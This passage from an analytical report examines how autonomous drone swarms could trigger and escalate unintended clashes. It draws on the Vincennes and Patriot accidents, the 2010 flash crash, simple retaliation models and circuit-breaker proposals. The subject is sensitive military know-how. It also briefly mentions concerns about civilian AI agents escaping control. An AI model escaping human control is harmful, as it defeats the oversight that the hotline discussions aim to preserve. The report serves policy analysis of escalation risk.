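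The Seventh Review Conference of the convention opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Russia held up the first day by objecting to observers taking part. About 100 states supported binding rules, but a draft deal on the last day asked them only to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*.

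The positions of some important countries are unclear. RBC-Ukraine's summary lists France and Germany among the states that resisted a binding treaty, while IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating one. France had told the September meeting that it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one that everybody accepted, which may explain why the reports differ. RBC-Ukraine also counts China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, although China had abstained the month before.

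The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise under which government experts have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns on international law, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts will still need a consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text in 2028 as well.

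The experts' work has concentrated on civilians and the laws of war. In den Bosch's September summary of the agreed elements covered the definition, humanitarian law, human control, measures to reduce risks and rules on responsibility. It included no measure to stop machines from retaliating against each other, such as a distance between swarms, a limit on return fire or a procedure for reporting an accident. Some of the elements could still help indirectly, because a weapon that people understand and control is less likely to start a fight by mistake. The new mandate would allow the experts to add rules on escalation if states wanted them.

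### Talks between the United States and China

Two rivals could agree on limits without consensus among 128 countries. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. This addresses the fear that software might launch a nuclear missile, but not Johnson's scenario, in which frightened leaders decide to launch one themselves.

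Trump and Xi went further on 19 November 2026, by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

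Taken literally, Bessent's first phrase would require a person to take part whenever a drone returned fire, which is stricter than current US policy. The second is much looser. Neither government would likely call the loss of a few drones at a border a major military action, yet such a loss could start a chain of retaliation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US research group, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would struggle to determine which decisions a person must make.

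The two countries are also setting up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. They agreed on it in September and planned to work out the details at the November summit, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Public discussion of the channel has mostly concerned civilian AI agents that escape control and people who use AI for cyberattacks. Neither government has clearly said that the channel would cover a clash between military drones. If it did, an officer could use it to tell the other side that a swarm had malfunctioned. But the officer would first have to know what the swarm had done, and the other side would have to believe the explanation.

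## How unintended engagements begin and how the other side reads them

After a mistaken attack, the officer who picks up a hotline has to explain why the weapon fired. Finding out could take weeks, because the mistake may have occurred anywhere between the sensor and the weapon, and its cause may be a choice an engineer made years earlier.

### From sensor to weapon

An autonomous drone detects an object, classifies it, checks whether it is friendly and applies a rule about what the drone may attack. A commander's order can still change the outcome if it arrives in time. The drones in the following examples are invented.

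The software may misclassify an object. From above, a lorry loaded with drainage pipes looks much like a rocket launcher, so a drone searching for launchers might attack it.

Software is also less reliable in conditions its designers did not expect. If a drone learned to recognise tanks from summer pictures, snow could hide the outlines it relies on, and the drone might attack a snow-covered bus. Tests in summer would not reveal the fault. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, describes a real failure of this kind, although that failure led to a missed target instead of a mistaken attack. In 1991 a Patriot air defence battery in Saudi Arabia failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers. The battery's computer had been running for so long that its tracking became imprecise. Engineers had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority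 because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

An enemy can deliberately cause a drone to attack the wrong target. If the enemy put a transmitter that imitates an air defence radar on the roof of a clinic, a drone that homes in on radars would attack the clinic.

Armed forces identify their own aircraft with transponders that answer a coded radio signal, a method known as identification friend or foe (IFF). If a drone's transponder loses power, another drone from the same side may get no answer and shoot it down. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because many civilian aircraft cannot answer a military code either.

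A lawful order can lead to an unwanted attack if drones lose communications. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy military vehicles crossing a bridge, then learns that refugees have started to cross and orders the drones back. If jamming blocks the recall order, the drones will still carry out the attack.

The last kind of failure can occur even when all the equipment works. A commander might tell drones to attack any boat that approaches a warship at more than 30 knots, without thinking of a coastguard boat rushing to rescue a sailor. A drone would measure the speed correctly, follow the rule and attack the rescuers.

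### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a powerful radar to computers that could track many aircraft at once, but it was not an autonomous weapon in the modern sense. It could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to identify the aircraft, and the captain decided to fire.

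The USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes, partly from the ship's data tapes. The airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian IFF code. But one operator's console briefly registered a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had aimed his equipment at the airport and it would not follow the airliner unless he adjusted it by hand.

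The military code never appeared again, but the crew did not change the aircraft's label. Only one officer questioned it, suggesting that the aircraft might be an airliner. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar.

As the aircraft came closer, a crewman reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the screen in front of him, and the large displays the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. The captain had less than a minute for the final decision, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

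The commanders who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Software would have read the altitude correctly, which might have spared the airliner if Crist was right, but if Crowe was right, software with the same rules would probably have fired too.

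Those rules had changed after an Iraqi attack mistakenly hit the US frigate *Stark* in May 1987. The navy then made clear to its commanders that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them, a change that probably made the next unintended engagement more likely.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot system that shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, the system's maker, describes it as having automated operations that a person can override. Even in automatic mode, it is a ground-based defence that a crew supervises, which makes it very different from a drone sent out to search for targets.

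On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found faults at almost every stage. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, so a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's IFF did not respond, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF check. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other aircraft nearby. They followed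 their rules of engagement, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the arrangement and how it failed. Radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

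Patriots engaged nine real missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but almost one in five of their engagements was against their own side. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a tiny error rate made mistakes a large share of all engagements. The share could be higher still for drones patrolling a tense border, because if neither country is attacking, every attack that the software detects is a false alarm.

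### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports and stop looking for evidence against it. The loss of the Tornado is a clear example. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but spent little time teaching them to spot false alarms. The Defense Science Board concluded that this approach suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

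Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles, whose commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. The army at first told crews not to use this mode, but came to rely on it after Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991. Hawley warned of the danger in 1992, to no effect.

Flight 655 is a weaker example, although Tracy's article in The Forge blames Aegis for the misidentification. The ship's sensor data were accurate, and the air defence officer trusted his colleagues more than his screen. A medical team suggested that the false report of a descent might be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack may reject information that does not fit. The computer still contributed, because once someone had entered the aircraft as an "F-14", the label looked like an established fact.

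Better training may not be enough. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that badly designed controls and displays contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. *Machine Failing* traces both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot accidents to the way the military buys software. Operators often try a system only near the end of its development, when it is too late and too expensive to change the basic design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) applies the same argument to AI weapons and calls for officials to certify each design before they award a contract.

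The officer who decides to launch a drone could trust it too much, even if humans are out of the loop when it attacks. After 50 successful missions, that officer may stop asking whether the next one will take place in the same conditions, much as the army did with Patriot after 1991.

### What the other side sees

The victims of a mistaken attack see the damage, but most of the evidence that it was a mistake is in the attacker's computers. In 2003 a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board says the crew took the battery for an enemy system. They could not tell whether the radar was tracking them by mistake or was about to guide a missile, even though it belonged to their own side.

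Iranian leaders treated the destruction of Flight 655 as deliberate. Tracy reports that Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Tracy describes decades of resentment but no Iranian attack in reply. The Iranian reading was understandable, since one of the world's most advanced warships had destroyed an airliner climbing along its usual route. An enemy might find a deliberate attack easier to believe than such a series of blunders.

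The first American explanation made it harder to believe that the shootdown was a mistake. Crowe said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the navy's investigation found that it had been flying more slowly, climbing, and inside the corridor. These errors all made the airliner look more like an attacker, so an Iranian official could reasonably have suspected a cover-up. But the ship's report had included the false descent, so Crowe may have been repeating what the crew sincerely believed. When US officials published the findings, they denied negligence, planned no discipline and said Iran bore a heavy responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

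A drone's recordings could correct a false account sooner than a frightened crew's memories could, if the drone's owner could recover the recordings and was willing to share them.

A government may also claim a malfunction that never happened. It could destroy a rival's radar, watch how the defences respond and then blame the software. The rival cannot check this excuse, and making it requires no sacrifice, so the rival has reason to doubt true admissions as well. To be believed, an honest government would have to do something that a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as withdrawing its drones from the area or handing over the raw sensor data.

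### Leys's scenarios

Doubt about the cause of an attack can sometimes help to end a crisis. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a Russian air defence battery that shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying several prominent politicians in Turkish airspace. Russia says the battery's autonomous targeting may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands military action from its NATO ally, the United States. Leys reasons that if no one is to blame, there is no one to retaliate against, and suggests that Washington could use the possibility of an accident as a reason to ask for inspections instead, whether or not it believed Russia.

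He accepts that leaders might hold Russia responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility. Under his solution, a government that escapes punishment by blaming its software also has a reason to try the same excuse again, a drawback he does not discuss.

In another of his scenarios, four autonomous drones escort a US F-35 through airspace that China claims. A Chinese drone harasses them and comes very close. One escort's software classifies the jet as in danger. The escort is too close to fire safely, so it rams the Chinese drone. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more patrols. The escort may have done just what its programmers intended, but China cannot tell whether the software or the pilot triggered the ramming. Like Lin-Greenberg, Leys expects more restraint when no pilot has died, and he thinks autonomous weapons may make such crises "more likely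 but less dangerous".

In a third scenario, a US drone identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air defence system as hostile and fires first. Both machines are destroyed along with their records, so neither government can find out why the fighting began. In the war that follows, the United States loses contact with several autonomous submersibles that have orders to sink Chinese warships. Two weeks later, during a ceasefire, one of them sinks a cruiser. American officials admit they cannot recall the others, and China breaks off the talks.

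The American explanation is true, and China can believe it and still be alarmed, because it means another ship could sink the next day. A government that blames a malfunction has to show both that it did not intend the attack and that it has regained control of the weapon.

Leys presents these scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions. They show how an unintended attack could affect negotiations, but not how often leaders would choose restraint.

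### The first hour after a mistake

Suppose two countries, North and South, patrol opposite banks of a river with small armed drones. One of South's drones swerves towards the river to avoid a flock of birds. The software on one of North's drones classifies the swerve as the start of an attack, and North's drone shoots South's down. A second South drone films the shot. North's drones send their supervisor short text messages, but keep their video on board until they land.

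| Time after the shot | What North knows | What South knows | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | The software has recorded an attack and a successful shot. No person knows yet. | One drone has stopped transmitting, and another has filmed a flash. No person knows yet. | Only what programmers allowed beforehand. South's second drone could fire back, turn away or continue its patrol. |
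| One minute | The supervisor has read "hostile drone destroyed" but has seen no video. | The duty officer knows that North shot down a drone that had no orders to attack. | Either officer could pull the drones back, send more or call the other side. South's officer could also order an attack on the drone that fired. |
| One hour | The drone has landed. Engineers have watched the video and suspect a mistake. | Officers have checked their records and are sure that nobody ordered an attack. | North could admit the mistake, stay silent or insist that South attacked first. South could protest, ask for the video, shoot down another drone or strike the base. |

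After one minute, both officers believe that the other side attacked. North's supervisor has the software's conclusion but not the evidence behind it, much as the captain of the *Vincennes* was told that an aircraft was an F-14. A message such as "drone turned towards us, possible attack" would have given the supervisor more reason to wait.

After an hour, North could explain what happened, but South might not believe it. South's officers know that their drone was not attacking, and might think that North invented the threat afterwards. North would be even harder to believe if it had already announced that it repelled an attack, because it would have to contradict itself, as the United States did in 1988. It would do better to say publicly only that a shooting had occurred and that it was investigating, and to pull its drones back in the meantime.

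This assumes that South's second drone did not fire back. If its software had returned fire within the first second, North's supervisor would have received reports of two attacks by South, one imaginary and one real, and could not have told from the messages which was which.

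## When retaliation grows, when it dies out, and whether people can stop it

If South's second drone fires back across the river, North's drones may return fire. The exchange could end after a few shots or destroy a whole force. The outcome depends largely on how many drones each side destroys in return for each one it loses.

### A simple model

That number is a side's response ratio. South's ratio is a and North's is b. If North's drones shoot down one South drone by mistake, South's drones destroy a of North's in return. North then destroys a × b drones, South destroys a × b × a, and so on. Each pair of replies multiplies the losses by a × b, so retaliation grows if a × b is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

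Suppose both ratios are 0.8, perhaps because some shots miss. After the first loss, the replies destroy 0.8 drones on average, then 0.64, then 0.51. The exchange dies out, and the average total loss, including the first drone, approaches 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5 drones.

Now suppose both ratios are 1.2, because each government wants to hit back slightly harder than its rival did. If each reply takes two seconds and neither side runs out of drones, the thirtieth reply comes after one minute and destroys about 237 drones, bringing combined losses to about 1,420. If each side started with 500 drones, South would lose its last one after 56 seconds and North would have about 50 left.

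Because the ratios multiply, an exchange can die out even if one side retaliates harshly. If South destroyed two drones for each one it lost and North destroyed only 0.4, the product would be 0.8 and the exchange would die out after about 15 losses.

An exchange could escalate even under a rule of one drone for one drone if each side overcounted its own losses. With accurate counts, the exchange would continue at the same level until something else stopped it. But if each side overcounted by 20%, it would count 10 lost drones as 12 and destroy 12 in return. The actual ratio would then be 1.2, and the exchange would grow as in the second example.

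Overcounting is plausible because a drone that has lost its radio link looks to its own side much like one the enemy has shot down. Other errors reduce retaliation. If the software overcounted by 20% but a fifth of its attacks missed, the ratio would be 0.96, and the exchange would fade after about 25 losses. A government therefore could not tell from its written rule alone whether retaliation would grow.

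Chance also matters, especially at the start. Suppose the number of drones destroyed in retaliation for each loss varies randomly around an average of 1.2, following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. About 69% of exchanges that began with one lost drone would then die out, compared with only about 2% of those that began with ten. Several small border clashes could therefore end harmlessly under rules that would let a larger one grow.

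### What the model leaves out

The model holds the ratios constant, but targets become harder to find as a force shrinks. If the number of drones each reply destroyed fell in proportion to the number the enemy had left, a ratio of 1.2 would fall to 1 once each side had lost a sixth of its force. Retaliation would then start to fade, and each side would lose roughly a third of its drones in total instead of nearly all.

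Many small drones destroy themselves when they hit their target, which uses up supplies faster. If every hit destroyed the attacking drone, both forces of 500 would run out of drones after about 50 seconds.

Distance slows the exchange. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers only 33 metres in two seconds, so replying within two seconds requires swarms that are very close together or drones that carry guns. If a drone had to cross 500 metres to ram its target, each reply would take 30 seconds, and the losses that took one minute in the earlier example would take 15 minutes. Drones with no enemy within reach cannot reply, so a clash might use up the drones on one stretch of the river and leave the rest of both forces intact.

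A cap on retaliation would end the exchange whatever the ratios were, and a threshold could prevent it from starting. If both sides' software ignored any loss of fewer than five drones, South would lose one drone to North's mistake and would not retaliate. However, North could then deliberately shoot down four drones at a time without triggering retaliation.

Deliberate restraint by one side can reverse the growth. If South halved its ratio to 0.6 while North kept 1.2, the product would be 0.72 and the exchange would die out after about six losses. But South would lose five drones for every three it destroyed.

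The model also counts only drones. South could answer the loss of ten drones with a single strike on a crewed base, which would escalate the conflict even though the number of attacks had fallen.

### Tit for tat with mistakes

The response ratio concerns the size of each reply. Game theorists have also studied how long a feud lasts after a mistake, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (here, hold fire) or defect (attack). Each gets 3 points if both hold fire and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more in any single round by attacking, whatever the other does, but two players who always hold fire score more than two who always attack.

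*The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in a tournament between computer programs, with 200 moves in each game. The winner was tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

Tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. In an example from University of Helsinki lecture notes (2011), one of two tit-for-tat players misreads a friendly move as an attack. That player attacks in the next round, the other copies the attack a round later, and they take turns attacking until another mistake occurs. While they alternate, each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

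While the players are taking turns to attack, the next mistake is equally likely to end the fighting or make it worse. If the player whose turn it is to attack holds fire by accident, peace returns. If the other player attacks by accident, both then attack in every round. Getting from alternating attacks back to peace takes three mistakes on average, or about 150 rounds if each player makes a mistake in 1% of its moves.

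A more forgiving version, generous tit for tat, sometimes leaves an attack unanswered. If one attack in three goes unanswered, each round of a feud has a one-in-three chance of being the last. The feud lasts three rounds on average, and the chance of ten retaliations in a row is less than 2%.

With these payoffs, a player can forgive at most one attack in three before occasional attacks start to benefit the opponent. An opponent who attacks once and then goes back to holding fire gains 2 points in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the victim retaliates in the next round, the opponent gets 0 instead of 3. A victim who forgives one time in three retaliates the other two times, so the opponent loses 2 points on average in that round, which cancels the gain.

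Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that generous tit for tat won a computer simulation that allowed for errors, according to the University of Helsinki notes. Frozen Evolution gives the strategy's forgiveness rate as 30%, which is close to the limit.

Forgiveness would also reduce the response ratio. If two forces with ratios of 1.2 each ignored a third of their losses at random, their ratios would fall to 0.8. The exchange that destroyed an entire force within a minute would instead die out after about five losses.

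*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes two remedies other than generosity. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two attacks in a row, while win-stay, lose-shift changes its behaviour after a poor result. If both players use win-stay, lose-shift and one attacks by mistake, both attack in the next round, do badly, and return to peace. But against an enemy that always attacks, this strategy would hold fire every second round.

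A player can also show contrition by accepting retaliation for its own mistake without hitting back. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to mistakes, but that contrition restores cooperation even faster against players that have. A drone could use contrition only after mistakes it detected. If a faulty switch made it fire, it might record the fault at once, but North's drone classified a swerve as an attack and had no data indicating that this was wrong.

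These results apply to armed swarms only if both sides can survive an attack. In the game, the victim always gets another move, but a swarm that strikes first might leave its enemy unable to retaliate, which makes a surprise attack worth more. If a surprise attack were worth 6 points instead of 5, the limit on forgiveness would fall from one in three to zero. Weapons that make striking first more valuable therefore make mistakes more dangerous and leave less room to forgive them.

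### Two booksellers on Amazon

Computer programs have already escalated against each other, though with prices instead of weapons. The Amazon case that Altmann and Sauer mention involved two sellers of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reproduces an account by the biologist Michael Eisen, who watched the two prices for more than a week.

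Once a day, the seller profnath slightly undercut its rival, bordeebook, by setting its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own the book and wanted enough margin to buy profnath's copy if someone placed an order.

The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so the prices rose by nearly 27% a day. Eisen pointed out that a spiral needs only two factors whose product is greater than 1, which is the same condition as in the response-ratio model. Profnath's rule lowered the price, but profnath would have had to undercut its rival by more than 21% to stop the growth.

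Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. One seller's correction was enough to bring both prices down because the other seller's program followed it.

The sellers had far more time than a drone commander would. A price of $134.97 rising 27% a day takes about 51 days to reach the peak. But apparently nobody was watching, so the spiral continued. A slow exchange gives people a chance to intervene only if somebody monitors it. The case is otherwise weak evidence about war, because the programs were designed to sell a book and, as Altmann and Sauer note, nobody paid the absurd price.

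### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash involved many more programs and moved much faster. According to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the final report by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, share indexes were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they suddenly fell another 5 to 6%, then recovered almost as quickly.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed the event from records of individual trades. It began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the share prices of 500 large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out, a person could have managed the sale, but the company used a program. It aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous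 minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, first bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them, often to one another. Regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect (Mother Jones, 2010). Each resale added to the trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:27, the E-mini fell by more than 5%. Orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

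At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that such a halt takes effect when the next trades would set off a chain of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls below a set level. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and then began to rise.

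The high-frequency traders made the fall worse but did not cause it, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Their combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. They traded during the fall much as they had on the three previous days, but rules that did little harm in a calm market sped up the decline. This suggests that drone software could behave normally through months of quiet patrols and still intensify a clash.

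However, the crash began with a person's decision to sell an unusually large number of contracts on a bad day for the market, so it is better evidence that programs can amplify a shock than that they will start a crisis by themselves. Smaller crashes are much more common, and Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that they and the halts that stop them occur daily. Most harmful interactions between trading programs evidently stay small or end quickly when safeguards work.

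### A halt on one exchange

The E-mini trades on only one exchange, so the five-second halt applied to everyone trading it. Shares in individual companies trade on many exchanges, and the safeguards for them worked less well.

The New York Stock Exchange had a rule for slowing trading in a share whose price moved too fast, but other exchanges did not have to follow it. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) reports that New York slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders then moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble fell for another 83 seconds, and Accenture shares traded at one cent 104 seconds after New York slowed trading in them.

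CME Group runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, so it had an interest in blaming the other exchanges. It gives 3M as a third example, but by its own figures 3M reached its lowest price almost five minutes before New York slowed trading. The regulators, the CFTC and SEC, were more cautious. They reported that some people thought New York's rule had made the fall worse by driving orders elsewhere, while others thought it had given buyers time to enter the market.

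The exchanges also had a circuit breaker for the whole market, but it required a fall of at least 10%. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9% that day, so the breaker was not triggered. Regulators later added circuit breakers for individual shares. A limit for drones could fail in the same way if a government set it for the largest war it feared and a smaller clash stayed below it.

### Where the analogy with war fails

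No authority can halt both sides in a war, and no one can reverse the destruction of a drone or the death of its launch crew. After the flash crash, by contrast, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from the earlier level.

Traders also stand to profit from buying once a price has fallen far enough, and their purchases push it up again. An army that sees its enemy weaken, however, may have more reason to attack. The E-mini's quick recovery is therefore weak evidence of how fast fighting between two swarms would subside after a pause.

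In *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader argue that the comparison should make people more worried about war. They reason that if programs can cause a crash in a tightly regulated market, armed systems could cause a similar disaster even more easily on a battlefield. That is plausible, but they go further than the trading records support when they call high-frequency trading programs the crash's "primary drivers". They also assume that military software would be designed to maximise its chance of winning and would therefore often choose to escalate, which would not be true of a drone with a fixed rule of one reply for each loss.

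### How much time people have

Whether a supervisor could stop two swarms depends mainly on the time between replies. The table applies the response-ratio model to two forces of 500 drones, each with a response ratio of 1.2. The middle column is for swarms that are very close together or armed with guns, and the right-hand column is for drones that must fly 500 metres to ram a target.

| Time since the first loss | Total drones lost, with a reply every 2 seconds | Total drones lost, with a reply every 30 seconds |
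|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 87 | 2 |
| 1 minute | South has no drones left | 4 |
| 3 minutes | The exchange is over | 13 |
| 10 minutes | The exchange is over | 225 |
| 14 minutes | The exchange is over | South has no drones left |

A commander who took three minutes to decide, in line with Altmann and Sauer's estimate, would be too late in the first case. In the second case, the commander would have lost only a handful of drones by then and could still prevent most of the damage. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and made the wrong decision, so a commander who has time to act may still not have time to find out what is happening.

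A supervisor with orders to stop the swarm after any unexplained loss might react within ten seconds. But they would be following a rule, not judging the situation, and software could follow the same rule faster. The five-second halt worked this way. People had written the rule long before the crash, so nobody had to decide that day whether to halt.

Human intervention can also make things worse. *Preventing a flash war* argues that investors deepened the flash crash by selling as prices fell. A supervisor who sees only reports of enemy attacks might similarly send more drones.

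Any order to stop must get past the enemy's jamming. Even if the enemy is jamming only to protect itself, it also blocks the order that would have ended the attack. Both armies could be trying to call off their drones while each jams the other's order.

The order would not have to reach every drone. With both ratios at 1.2, retaliation would die out if South stopped about a third of its drones, provided the others did not fire more. If both governments gave the order, each would have to stop only about one drone in six. But a jammer that covers the whole area may keep the order from reaching any of the drones.

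If the drones withdrew by default when they lost contact, jamming would stop the exchange instead of prolonging it.

### False alarms in the Cold War

False warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War had ordinary causes. Altmann and Sauer mention sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes that someone accidentally fed into a warning system.

Officers had time to find these errors because the weapons would have had a long way to travel. Bombers and cruise missiles would have taken several hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles between 10 and 30 minutes. An exchange with a reply every two seconds would reach 300 replies in ten minutes.

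Waiting also produced evidence, because if the warning was false, no missile landed and the case for restraint grew stronger with every minute. In a clash between swarms, waiting can weaken that case, because return fire seems to confirm the original false alarm.

The Cold War record is encouraging about human judgement, but it consists of a few cases that may have involved luck. The officers also knew that a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy their own country. A supervisor who risks only some cheap drones might be less reluctant to let an attack continue.

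### A circuit breaker on one side

*Preventing a flash war* proposes an international treaty that would require circuit breakers in all military AI systems. If fighting escalated too fast, the breakers would pause or reduce attacks on both sides but leave surveillance running so commanders could see what was happening. The trigger would be an "escalation metric" based on changes such as more combatants, new battlefronts and a wider range of weapons.

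Those changes would usually take hours or days to measure. Two neighbouring swarms would need a quicker trigger, such as ten losses within 20 seconds. The two sides would also have to count in the same way, or one might stop while the other continued. According to the proposal, an aggressor could exploit the breaker by staying below the limit, and defenders might have to accept short-term defeats. Few governments would agree to that unless they were very confident that their rival's breaker worked.

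A government could install a breaker without a treaty. Suppose South's drones stop firing once South has lost ten. With both ratios at 1.2 and a reply every two seconds, they stop after 16 seconds, when South has lost about 12 drones and North about nine. If North's drones fire only in retaliation, they then stop too. The Amazon spiral ended in much the same way, when one seller's price dropped and the other's followed.

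But if North's drones keep attacking whether or not South fires, South could lose its other 488 drones without destroying another of North's. Similarly, when New York slowed share trading, people who still wanted to sell moved to other exchanges.

South could protect itself better by reducing its fire than by stopping completely. If its ratio dropped to 0.6 after ten losses, its drones could still shoot at some of their attackers, and retaliation would fade unless North's ratio rose above about 1.67. North might raise its ratio if it learned about the limit.

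A one-sided breaker can therefore end an accidental exchange with an enemy whose software only reacts, but it offers little protection against a deliberate attack. South would not know which it was facing when the breaker took effect. To find out, it could pause for five seconds and see whether North's drones stopped too. If they did, both governments could keep their drones apart until people had spoken. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise recommend a coordinated procedure for traders returning after a trading halt, so that they don't rush to act first. If North kept attacking, South's software could resume firing after losing a few more drones. South could still mistake an accident for a deliberate attack if jamming had kept some of North's drones from learning that the shooting had stopped.

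## Whether behaviour against an opposing agent can be known before combat

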